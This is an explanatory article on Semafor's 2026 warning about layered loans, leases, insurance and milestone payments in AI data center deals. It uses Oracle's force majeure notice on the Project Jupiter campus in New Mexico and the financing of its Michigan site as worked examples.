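# Semafor's 2026 warning about layered loans, insurance and milestone payments in AI data center deals

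## What the Semafor article argued and what had just happened

Companies such as OpenAI train and run their artificial intelligence models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that need a great deal of electricity. One big site can cost tens of billions of dollars, and many of the companies involved cannot or would rather not pay that from their own cash. They instead combine bank loans, bonds, long leases, guarantees and insurance policies into a deal in which each contract depends on other parties keeping to theirs.

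On September 24, 2026, the news outlet Semafor published *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, a warning about AI data center deals by its business and finance editor, Liz Hoffman. (In Jenga, players pull wooden blocks out of a tower until it collapses.) Hoffman (2026) described the deals as a "patchwork" of loans, insurance policies and payments due at milestones, and argued that a single part "falling out of place" can expose a deal's financial backers and insurers to losses. The piece ran under Semafor's "View" label, which marks it as the author's argument and not a news report. This account of Hoffman's argument is based only on the headline and published summary, and the deals, figures and explanations come from other sources.

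### The Oracle notice

Hours before Hoffman's piece appeared, Bloomberg News reported that Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, had sent a "force majeure" notice over Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's duty when an event outside its control interferes. According to KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, a Reuters story on the Bloomberg report, Oracle wanted the right to delay payments if the campus did not open in 2028 as planned, and was not trying to leave as main tenant. Oracle told Reuters that the project "remains on our planned schedule". Blue Owl, the investment firm that owns the campus's developer, said the notice did not change the project's financial commitments.

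Reuters could not verify the report that morning. By mid-afternoon it had its own source, whose account appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl also replied as if the notice existed, so there is little doubt that Oracle sent one.

Oracle's notice probably prompted Hoffman's article, but this is an inference, because neither the headline nor the summary names Oracle. The article does carry a photograph of Oracle's logo, and Semafor published it at 2:46 p.m. Eastern time on the day the news broke. The next morning, Semafor ran a news item on the notice, illustrated with an Oracle logo by the same photographer. That item, *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026), linked the notice to the risks of the whole AI building program. Hoffman may well have had other deals in mind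 too.

### Who pays whom

Project Jupiter is a convenient example because most of the usual parties to such a deal are visible in it.

The AI company, here OpenAI, comes first because its demand for computing is the reason for the building. It buys computing capacity from Oracle under a broader agreement between the two companies. The campus is part of Stargate, the $500 billion building program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

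Oracle, the tenant, leases the data center, and its rent repays the project's debt. The developer, Blue Owl's subsidiary Stack Infrastructure, builds and owns the site.

A developer usually sets up a project company, a separate legal entity that owns one data center, borrows against it and receives its rent. The owners put some of their own money into the project company as equity, which absorbs losses before the lenders lose anything.

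Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, reports that about 20 banks lent some $18 billion for Project Jupiter in 2025, and that Oracle's promise to lease the site helped the developers get the money. Banks that arrange a loan this large commonly sell parts of it to other lenders, which is called syndication. The construction loan is temporary. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* explains that once a building operates and earns predictable rent, its owners typically look for permanent, longer-term funding. Replacing the construction loan with that debt is called refinancing.

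Reduced to its regular payments, the chain looks like this:

AI company → (fees for computing) → tenant → (rent) → project company → (interest and repayment) → lenders

The owners keep any rent left after the lenders are paid. At Project Jupiter, the tenant, Oracle, has an especially large obligation because it is responsible for the debt costs, according to the source in BNN Bloomberg. During construction, most of the money flows the other way, from the lenders and owners to the project company and then to the builders. Some payments in either direction are milestone payments, which are due only when a stated event occurs, such as the connection of power.

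When insurers sell policies, they are outside the chain, collecting premiums and paying out only if a particular thing goes wrong. Credit insurance pays a lender if a borrower fails to pay, and delay cover pays for income lost when insured damage makes a project open late. But insurers can also be part of the chain as lenders. *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role* (Coulton, Messina and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the buyers of very long-term data center debt. An insurance company could therefore lose money on a failed project through a claim on a policy, a bond it holds, or both. Hoffman's summary mentions insurance policies, so at least part of the exposure it describes presumably comes through claims.

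When an AI company's credit is too weak to satisfy a landlord or lender, another company sometimes joins the deal. OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly unlikely to default. In an earlier column, *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, Hoffman (2026) described how the chipmaker Nvidia gave OpenAI a $250 billion backstop so that it could lease space at a very large data center, in effect lending OpenAI its own rating. Broadcom, another chip company, had done the same for Anthropic a few weeks earlier. At Project Jupiter, the banks rely on Oracle for the rent, and Oracle bears the risk that OpenAI can't pay its bills.

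### Why the builders borrow through project companies

Part of the answer is the amount of money needed. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) puts 2025 AI revenues at roughly $60 billion and capital spending at roughly $400 billion. AI income falls far short of that spending and probably will for some time. Borrowing doesn't cover the whole difference, because some of the companies have large profits from other businesses. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $5.3 trillion in capital spending from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported first-quarter 2026 results. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the yearly financing need will pass $900 billion by 2028. For comparison, all S&P 500 companies together spent about $950 billion on capital projects in 2024.

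Oracle has less financial flexibility than most companies building AI data centers. Kruppa wrote in *Cash-Strapped Oracle Issues Chip-Backed Debt* that the company had committed to building huge data centers for OpenAI without having the cash to do so. By August 2026, it was relying on a combination of corporate financing, customer-supplied hardware, and loans taken out by developers, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* (2026).

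The project company takes out those developer loans, which are a form of project finance. Morgan Lewis' *Project Finance in the Data Center Sector* (2026) defines this as lending in which lenders rely mainly on the revenues of the asset they are financing. If the project company cannot pay, lenders can take the building and whatever rent it earns, but they generally cannot pursue the developer for the rest unless someone has given a guarantee. A developer with ten sites can therefore lose one and keep the other nine. Lenders accept this because they get first claim on a particular building with a particular tenant, and they can judge that risk without assessing everything else the developer owns.

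Milbank (2026), a law firm, describes one such deal from May 2026 on which it advised. A company's wholly owned subsidiary sold $4.6 billion of secured notes to help pay for a data center and substation in Storey County, Nevada. The site will have 200 megawatts of computing capacity, all leased to one tenant with an investment-grade rating. The subsidiary owes the debt, and the tenant's rent is the obvious source of repayment.

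The tenant also benefits because it can use a data center without taking out the construction loan. Until the lease begins, the future rent may not appear on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. Quinn Emanuel counts more than $120 billion of data center spending that technology companies moved off their balance sheets in under two years. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, quotes an Oracle filing that lists $260 billion of additional lease commitments as of May 31, 2026, though this figure measures promised rent rather than spending. Almost all of the commitments are for data centers, with terms of fifteen to nineteen years, and none were on Oracle's balance sheet. Six months earlier, the total was $248 billion.

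Oracle has signed for that rent and is responsible for it even though the commitment is off its balance sheet. Peck compares the position to signing a lease on a vacation home that a contractor promises to finish by 2030. The tenant and the project company can also be less separate than an organization chart suggests. In the same filing, Oracle discloses that it has guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, so if that landlord fails to pay, its lenders can turn to Oracle directly.

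### What the falling tower stands for

The image of a toppling tower runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

It may mean that a deal can fail because one part of it fails. According to ArentFox Schiff, lenders look during construction at how well the building work is going, the tenant's credit, the expected rent, the developer's experience, access to power, and permits. Any one of these can go wrong even if the others don't. If the power arrives a year late, for example, the building opens late and the full rent may start late, while interest on the construction loan continues to build up. The project company could then run short of money even though the tenant, the developer and the banks were all solvent.

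It may also mean that the loss gets past the owners and reaches lenders and insurers. This is a stronger claim, because several things can stop a loss before it reaches them. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in Project Jupiter. If that and the $18 billion of loans were all the money in the project, the lenders' principal would be at risk only if the finished campus were worth over 14 percent less than it cost. The tenant might have to keep paying despite the delay, and would then bear the loss. And an insurer pays only for the events in its policy. Delay insurance covers delays caused by physical damage, so a project that opens late because it lacks a permit would normally have no claim. Whether a given failure reaches "backers and insurers" depends on the wording of contracts that outsiders seldom see.

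The remaining possibility is contagion: losses, or refusals to lend, that spread from one deal to others that had no fault of their own.

Hoffman makes the first two of these claims together in the summary's single sentence, writing that one element out of place can expose backers and insurers. The word "can" makes this a claim about how the deals are built, and the summary identifies no lender or insurer that has already lost money. It also doesn't mention one deal damaging another. The plural "towers" in the headline suggests wider trouble, but several deals could run into trouble from a shared cause, such as an electricity shortage, without damaging one another.

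Project companies give some reason to doubt that trouble would spread, since they exist largely to keep one building's debts separate from the next's. The trouble would have to spread through something the deals share, such as a bank, an insurer or a tenant. Oracle is an obvious candidate because it has promised $260 billion in rent across its future leases. Doubts about whether it will pay on time in New Mexico could easily extend to its other leases.

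At the time, Oracle's notice was mainly evidence that one part of one deal was under strain. The reports of September 24 describe no missed payment and no loss to a bank or an insurer. Three weeks later, Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, came closer to a claim about the whole market, writing that fear and exasperation among the lenders behind the AI boom was "sharpening noticeably". Frightened lenders can turn away sound projects along with bad ones, which would count as contagion even if no loan had yet defaulted.

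## How the loans depend on a tenant's lease

An unfinished data center is poor security for a loan because it earns nothing, few buyers would want it, and it may never work. Banks lend against such buildings mainly because a company with a good credit rating has already promised to rent them. The lease therefore has to be signed before the loan or at the same time. At another large Oracle site, in Michigan, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advised the developer on the lease and the financing together.

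### From a lease to long-term debt

The tenant signs the lease first, usually for fifteen years or more. For the lease to support a loan, the rent has to cover the interest and repayments with money left over, and the lease has to last at least as long as the debt. The exit terms matter just as much, because if the tenant can cancel or stop paying when the building is late, the risk of delay falls on the owners and then on the lenders.

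The project company then signs its right to the rent over to the lenders as collateral, and the tenant typically pays into an account that the lenders control. Lenders usually also take a mortgage on the land and building.

According to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, these loans now combine the covenants typical of project finance with the cash-flow sweeps common in real estate loans. Covenants are financial tests that the borrower has to keep passing, and sweeps send spare cash to the lenders to pay down the debt faster. Either can cut off the owners' income well before the project company misses a payment.

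The banks then lend for construction. They generally release the money in installments, called draws, as the builders finish each stage and an engineer confirms the work. Lenders normally also want to see that enough money remains to complete the building. If costs have risen, the owners may have to add equity before the next draw. Lenders can refuse a draw when something goes wrong, but a bank that stops lending halfway through has only an unfinished data center as security, so it often has good reason to keep funding a troubled project.

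The arranging banks rarely want to keep the whole loan, so they syndicate it. If buyers won't pay close to face value, the banks must either sell at a loss or hold more of the loan than they planned, which leaves less room to lend to the next project. Syndication spreads a possible loss among more lenders but doesn't reduce it. It can also make a troubled loan slower to renegotiate, because important changes, such as a later repayment date, usually need the consent of most or all of the lenders.

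The last step, refinancing, works only if the rent covers the payments at the interest rate new lenders charge. Suppose the owners want to replace an $18 billion construction loan with fifteen-year debt, repaid in equal yearly amounts. At 7 percent interest, the payments come to about $1.98 billion a year. If the rent is fixed at that amount and the interest rate turns out to be 8.5 percent, the rent supports only about $16.4 billion of debt. Even with the building finished and the tenant paying in full, the owners would have to find the other $1.6 billion, or the construction lenders would have to wait for it. These rates are assumptions, and real lenders would want the rent to exceed the payments by some margin.

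### The size and terms of the Jupiter loan

Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (November 7, 2025) names Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group as the administrative agents on Project Jupiter's loan. Administrative agents handle payments and communication between the borrower and the other lenders. If about 20 banks had split the $18 billion evenly, each would have lent about $900 million.

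Two months before the Project Jupiter loan, Mitsubishi UFJ and JPMorgan Chase were leading a debt package of about $38 billion for Oracle-connected data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). Together, the two loans came to about $56 billion and relied on rent from one company, Oracle.

Power Progress, a trade publication, gave the Jupiter loan's terms while the banks were still discussing them, so the final contract may differ:

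- **Interest:** 2.5 percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. The interest on the loan therefore rises and falls with short-term rates.
- **Maturity:** four years, with two options to extend by one year each.
- **Syndication:** a sale to additional banks and institutional investors, with commitments expected by late November 2025.

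On a fully drawn loan, the 2.5-point margin alone costs $450 million a year. If SOFR were 4 percent, total interest would be about $1.17 billion a year. A four-year loan from November 2025 would fall due in late 2029. The campus is planned to open in 2028, so the owners would have one to two years to get it working and refinance. Using both extensions would move the deadline to late 2031, though lenders usually attach conditions to them.

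The draw terms don't appear to be public, so it is unclear how much of the $18 billion the project company had borrowed when Oracle sent its force majeure notice in September 2026. That amount limits what the lenders can lose so far. For example, a bank that has promised $900 million and paid out $300 million can lose only the $300 million, although it may have to lend the rest.

With Blue Owl's equity of about $3 billion, the debt share of the project's funding is:

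debt ÷ (debt + equity) = 18 ÷ (18 + 3) ≈ 86 percent

The other 14 percent is the lenders' cushion against a fall in the campus's value, assuming the campus costs $21 billion and they have paid out the full $18 billion. Unpaid interest reduces this cushion. One year of it, at the rate assumed above, would raise the lenders' claim to $19.17 billion, and a 9 percent fall in the campus's value would then cause them a loss. The costs of a forced sale would reduce the cushion further.

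The equity figure is the less certain of the two. TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese news item on the loan, says only that Blue Owl invested "billions" of dollars. The cushion would shrink to 10 percent of the total if the equity were $2 billion, and would be about 22 percent if it were $5 billion.

The $21 billion may also not be the full cost. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the campus's planned size as 2.45 gigawatts, while the Michigan site is costing $16 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt. Companies measure capacity in different ways, and the two budgets may include different things, but Project Jupiter's lower budget per gigawatt suggests that it could need more money later. The effect on the present lenders would depend on whether that money came as equity or as more debt.

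S&P Global (2026) reports that Doña Ana County is also issuing industrial revenue bonds to finance the campus. A local government issues these bonds for a private project, and the project, not taxpayers, has to repay them. Developers often use them to reduce property tax and sometimes buy the bonds themselves, so the bonds may not bring in outside money. The calculation above therefore leaves them out.

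A 14 percent fall in value seems unlikely while Oracle pays its rent, because the rent is most of what a buyer would be paying for. Without Oracle, a fall that large is plausible, because the buyer would have to find a new tenant for a very large building in southern New Mexico designed for one kind of customer.

### Why the lease is only as good as Oracle

The lenders' main protection is therefore Oracle's ability to pay rent, probably into the 2040s. The three large rating agencies all rate Oracle investment grade, but only just. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, on July 9, 2026. S&P tied the cut to AI spending and to Oracle's shift toward cloud infrastructure, which brought in 27 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026 and should bring in almost 60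 percent by fiscal 2028.

Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle one notch higher. On November 2, Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating with a negative outlook, meaning a cut is more likely than a rise, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Fitch affirmed its BBB rating with a stable outlook the same day, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Fitch judged Oracle's financial flexibility sufficient, citing more than $37 billion of cash and securities.

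Rating agencies put a lot of weight on the ratio of a company's debt to its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). In *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Ranganathan puts Oracle's ratio at about 4.3, based on its reported figures for May 2026, which include $129.5 billion of debt. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all below 1. S&P, which makes its own adjustments, calculated 3.6 for Oracle at the same date. Its analyst Andrew Chang expects the ratio to peak at 4.4 over the following two fiscal years and said S&P could downgrade Oracle if it stayed above 4.5.

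At a ratio of 4.4, Oracle would reach 4.5 if its earnings were only about 2 percent lower than forecast and its debt were the same. One bad quarter wouldn't necessarily lead to a downgrade, since S&P is looking for a sustained breach. But a year's delay at a few large sites could plausibly lead to one, because Oracle would have much of the spending without the revenue.

Some commentators think the rating is already too high. In the Fortune article *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) argues that S&P's decision doesn't fit its own figures. In *AI Patient Zero*, a strongly bearish Substack analysis, Dubitsky (2026) calculates a ratio of 9.3 and argues that Oracle's ratings are six notches too high. Much of this dispute is about how to count leases and other commitments that Oracle doesn't report as debt, so Dubitsky's higher ratio doesn't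 mean that the agencies missed borrowing.

In the year to May 2026, Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash, and the company spent $55.7 billion on capital projects, up from $21.2 billion the year before, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026). Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, was therefore minus $23.7 billion. Oracle covered the difference mainly by borrowing and issued $43 billion of notes during the year.

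Customer prepayments made Oracle's next quarter look better. Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23.1 billion and capital spending of $28.5 billion for the three months to August, so free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. The operating cash included $11.4 billion of prepayments, without which free cash flow would have been about minus $16.8 billion. The prepayments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle now owes those customers computing services.

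Oracle also sold $20 billion of new shares in the quarter, and its borrowings fell slightly, to $125.3 billion. Revenue was 30 percent higher than a year earlier, and it held $36.4 billion in cash. These figures give no sign that Oracle is about to miss a rent payment. But the pressure to raise money has continued. In June, Oracle said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, but by November 2 Moody's was rating a planned $10 billion note issue.

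The longer-term risk is that Oracle's new data center leases run for fifteen to nineteen years, while its customer contracts last up to five. To fill a building for a fifteen-year lease, Oracle would have to renew or replace a five-year contract twice, at prices nobody can know today. Ranganathan reports that Chang called this an "absolutely key risk". OpenAI accounted for almost half of the $638 billion in future revenue that Oracle had under contract in May.

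Oracle's credit therefore depends in part on OpenAI's. In February 2026, after reports that a large Nvidia investment in OpenAI had stalled, Oracle posted that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments". Oracle's shares fell that day. Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*, attributes the fall to investors being reminded how exposed Oracle was. But the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default also fell, so the fundraising plan Oracle had announced the day before seems to have reassured bond investors.

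A tenant whose credit weakens can cause trouble for a project even while paying every bill. Ranganathan reports that the Michigan site's funding and the interest rate on Oracle's $10 billion revolving credit line are both explicitly linked to Oracle's credit rating. Oracle warned in its earnings report that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data center leases. Refinancing would also be harder, because new lenders would be assessing a less creditworthy tenant.

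Oracle's bondholders and a project's lenders don't always want the same thing. After the Jupiter notice, Peck suggested that bond investors could take some comfort from the idea that big cloud companies have leverage over their data center commitments. A portfolio manager she quotes said that nobody wants to pay rent on a building that doesn't exist. When Oracle can postpone a payment, it keeps more cash for its own creditors, and the project company has less for its creditors.

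### Rent that is not yet on the balance sheet

Oracle's future rent stays off its balance sheet because, under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease only when it begins, which is when the landlord makes the building available for use. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. Once the lease begins, the tenant records a liability for the remaining rent and an asset for the right to use the building.

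The liability is smaller than the total rent because a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a tenant paying $1 billion a year for fifteen years would record a liability of about $9.1 billion, compared with $15 billion in total rent.

Leaving the rent out until the lease begins makes some sense, because a tenant that has received nothing may owe nothing if the landlord never delivers the building. The reasoning is weaker where a tenant has agreed to pay some costs regardless, as Oracle reportedly has with the debt costs at Project Jupiter.

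Oracle's lease commitments rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter in late 2025, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*, noted that the figure came out in the fuller quarterly filing, a day after the earnings release and the call with analysts. By August 31, 2026, the total was $288 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). That is more than twice Oracle's borrowings, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the commitments include rent due many years from now.

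In December 2025, Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* put the combined data center lease obligations of cloud companies, including Oracle, Microsoft and Meta, at $500 billion. Oracle's obligations at the time were $248 billion, equal to about half that total, although it is a much smaller company than Microsoft or Meta.

Professional lenders know about these commitments. Analysts add them to their estimates, and Fitch has a separate downgrade threshold for the debt ratio that includes rents. A bank lending to Project Jupiter would have been careless to look only at the balance sheet. The accounting matters more for when the liabilities appear. Oracle expected most of the leases in its November 2025 total to begin by fiscal 2028, according to TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. As the buildings open, the liabilities will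 move onto Oracle's balance sheet and it will start paying rent, around the time the developers need to refinance their construction loans.

Leasing also leaves Oracle with fewer ways to raise money in an emergency. A company that owns its data centers can sell them or borrow against them. David Gonzales of Moody's told Ranganathan that Oracle can't do this with buildings it leases.

### How the Michigan site lost one investor and found others

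In October 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital announced a data center of more than 1 gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan. On December 17, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund the project, then priced at $10 billion. Oracle replied that its investment talks were "on schedule" but did not involve Blue Owl, according to Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears*. Oracle's shares closed 5.4 percent lower that day.

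Accounts of Blue Owl's reasons differ. The Financial Times pointed to Oracle's rising debt and spending. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Blue Owl was worried about delays and disliked the terms of the lease and the debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt. The terms seem the more likely reason, because Blue Owl had recently put equity into Project Jupiter, where it depends on the same tenant. But Oracle's finances may still have mattered, because an investor judges lease terms partly by who has to honor them.

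Replacing Blue Owl took about four months. At the end of January, Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that other investors had balked at the risks and that the investment firm Blackstone, already in talks to provide equity, was considering lending too. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* describes months of negotiations that put the development's future in doubt.

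On April 24, 2026, Related Digital (2026) announced that it had the money. Related Digital and funds affiliated with Blackstone supplied the equity. Bank of America structured the financing and sold $14 billion of bonds. Funds managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought about $10 billion of them, and other investors bought the rest, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. The deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), another of the developer's law firms. *Oracle Lands Financing for Michigan Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives the bonds' interest rate and maturity.

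The result differs from the Jupiter loan in several ways:

| | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Saline Township, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | About $18 billion, bank construction loan | $14 billion, long-term bonds |
| Equity | About $3 billion | About $2 billion |
| Debt share | About 86 percent | About 88 percent |
| Interest | Floating, 2.5 points above SOFR (as discussed in 2025) | Fixed at 7.5 percent |
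| Debt falls due | Late 2029, or late 2031 with both extensions | 2045 |
| Original lenders | About 20 banks | PIMCO-managed funds and other bond investors |

The Michigan owners don't have to refinance soon after the building opens, because their first debt is already long-term. In return, they pay 7.5 percent interest, or about $1.05 billion a year. The bondholders take on the construction risk now and Oracle's credit risk for almost two decades. They are protected by slightly less equity than the Jupiter banks, which expected to be repaid within four to six years if someone else took over the long-term risk.

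Blue Owl's decision delayed the Michigan financing and may have made it more expensive, but it doesn't seem to have cost any lender money. Construction started only in February 2026, so lenders had probably advanced little or nothing when Blue Owl left. They could still look at the lease, ask for better terms or walk away. At Project Jupiter, the banks had committed their $18 billion almost a year before Oracle's notice. A new investor could add money, but the existing lenders could no longer decline to join.

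## Payments tied to construction milestones, and the Project Jupiter notice

Most large payments in a data center deal fall due when the project reaches a milestone, such as the completion of a building or the arrival of electricity. Interest on the construction loan builds up daily regardless. If a milestone is late, someone has to pay that interest without the income that should have covered it, and the contracts determine who.

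### Who waits when a milestone slips

Loan draws protect the lenders, who withhold the money for any stage the builders miss. The project company and any builders it owes then have to wait, and the company may have to pay the builders from equity or stop work. The lenders' protection weakens as the project goes on, because a bank that has paid out 90 percent of its loan has little left to withhold.

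Rent that starts or rises when the site is ready protects the tenant from paying full price for a building it can't use. Until then, the project company doesn't receive the full rent it would use to repay its lenders. The timing depends on how the lease defines "ready", which could mean that the building is finished, has electricity, or has passed the tenant's tests. If the developer has to supply the power, full rent doesn't start until the building has it. If the tenant has to supply it, the developer can argue that full rent should start once the building is finished, even without power.

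Penalties for lateness usually take the form of liquidated damages, a sum the parties agree in advance, often per day, so that nobody has to prove the actual loss in court. A builder that finishes late pays them to the project company. A project company that hands over a building late may owe them to the tenant, sometimes as a credit against future rent. Contracts normally cap these payments. Suppose a builder's penalties are capped at $200 million. Interest on an $18 billion loan at 6.5 percent, the rate assumed earlier for Project Jupiter, is about $3.2 million a day, so $200 million would cover about two months of interest. The project company may also have to cover the difference if it owes the tenant more than the builder owes it.

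Some investors in AI companies also pay in stages. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying a portion as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems began operating. This would have protected Nvidia from paying for capacity that nobody built. If a site had opened late, OpenAI would have waited for its money, and companies that rely on payments from OpenAI, such as Oracle, might have waited too.

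That plan never became a binding contract. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed instead to put $30 billion into OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia had not paid any installments, because OpenAI had not expected to start up the first gigawatt until the second half of the year. Nvidia has also given OpenAI the $250 billion leasing backstop described earlier. Nvidia has to pay under the backstop only if OpenAI can't, whereas the staged investment would have given OpenAI cash as its building program succeeded.

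One event can affect several of these payments at once. The arrival of power might release the last part of a loan, start the full rent and stop the penalties. If the power is late, the loan money and full rent would be delayed and the penalties would continue. That is probably the simplest version of what Hoffman meant by one element falling out of place, and at Project Jupiter the power is late.

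### A campus that has to make its own electricity

Project Jupiter covers about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, in the corner of New Mexico that borders Texas and Mexico. Its four planned data center buildings, all very large, would together use 2.45 gigawatts. The published value of the full development is up to $165 billion, almost eight times the $21 billion of known loans and equity. Much of the difference is probably computing equipment. According to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by the research group Epoch AI, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI projects that in the last quarter of 2028 the campus will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, an older model that researchers use as a unit of measurement.

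The developers plan to generate the campus's electricity on site in a microgrid, a small power network that serves one customer or area, rather than rely on the public grid. This can save years of waiting for a grid connection, but the project then needs its own air permit and fuel supply.

The original design had two gas-fired power plants. The state received more than 7,000 public comments on their air permits, according to News From The States, and postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21, 2026, partly to make time for a public hearing. In early June, Lopez (2026) reported in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions* that Oracle had applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead of gas turbines and diesel generators.

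These fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still release carbon dioxide, but much less of the pollution that causes smog. Yucca Growth Infrastructure applied in April for permission to run up to 2,275 clusters of fuel cells with a combined capacity of 2,462 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), a company blog post based on regulatory filings and Bloomberg's reporting. Oracle says the fuel cells would emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than the turbines.

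Switching to fuel cells probably made eventual approval more likely, but the cells still needed the same gas, and the state now had a new application to examine less than two years before the campus was due to start opening.

### The pipeline and the permit

The gas is supposed to come through Green Chile, a 17.77-mile pipeline from the El Paso area that would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day. In January 2026, its owner, Energy Transfer, applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for approval. The line would cost roughly $60 million, or about a third of 1 percent of the bank loan for the campus.

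Part of the proposed route crossed state trust land, which New Mexico manages to raise money for schools and other public institutions. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state's land commissioner, refused access in March and again in July. According to Nexithon Technologies, she argued that the pipeline would enrich the companies and bring the state little revenue. Oracle had asked FERC in May to speed up its review so that gas could flow by August 15, and warned that costs "would increase substantially" otherwise. A filing in August moved the date to February 1, 2027.

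That delay alone shouldn't prevent a 2028 opening, because February 2027 is still eleven months before 2028. The air permit looks like the harder problem. On August 23, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process until further notice (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). Willis (2026) reported the next day, in *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias*, that Max Shepherd, the official due to run the hearing, had then stepped aside after environmental groups accused him of bias.

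The court lifted the stay on September 17. Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, reported that the justices voted unanimously to let the permit process continue and rejected an environmental challenge. So the project's legal position had improved a week before Bloomberg reported Oracle's notice. But the state still had to find a new hearing officer and was supposed to decide on the permit by November 23.

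The application's timetable is more worrying than any of these interruptions. It schedules construction of the microgrid to begin when the state issues the permit and to finish in November 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies. It also lists an approximate startup date of October 2026, which the developers plainly couldn't meet without a permit. They could install the fuel cells in batches, so part of the campus might still open in 2028. But if the November 2029 date is right, the campus won't have its full on-site power supply until a year or more after the planned opening. The banks' loan would also fall due that month if it has the four-year term they discussed and the owners don't extend it.

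### What the notice can do

A company that invokes force majeure usually has to show that the clause covers the event, that the event was outside the company's control, and that the event caused the delay. It also has to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. If it succeeds, it normally gets only as much extra time as the event took. The New Mexico court's halt, for example, lasted 25 days.

These clauses often require notice within days or weeks of learning about a problem, and a company that waits can lose its right to relief. This would explain why Oracle wrote to the developer about two years before it would need the protection, even though it said the same day that the project was on schedule. Peck likened the notice to an "FYI" to the developer, which means Oracle must still pay the lease.

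RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, thought the notice meant more than that. In a note quoted by Peck, its analysts wrote that Oracle's own view of the risks had changed enough "to warrant legal cover". RBC is probably right, because even if a contract sets a strict deadline for giving notice, somebody at Oracle had to decide that the delays were serious enough to call for it.

Oracle's public statements were more confident. It said that the project was on schedule and, according to KSL, told Reuters that it was "reimagining" the power plan as part of its commitment to New Mexico. The notice is also compatible with Blue Owl's statement that the financial commitments hadn't changed, since Blue Owl was describing what the parties had agreed to pay and Oracle was reserving a right over the timing of those payments.

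The lease itself isn't public. The best account of it comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, as reported by BNN Bloomberg:

- Oracle, not the developer, has to secure the power.
- Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances.
- Oracle pays the costs of the debt.
- Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9 percent a year on it during development. After completion, it expects to earn around 11 percent.
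- A delay under force majeure prolongs the period of lower rent. Blue Owl still receives the higher rent for as long as originally planned, but starting later.

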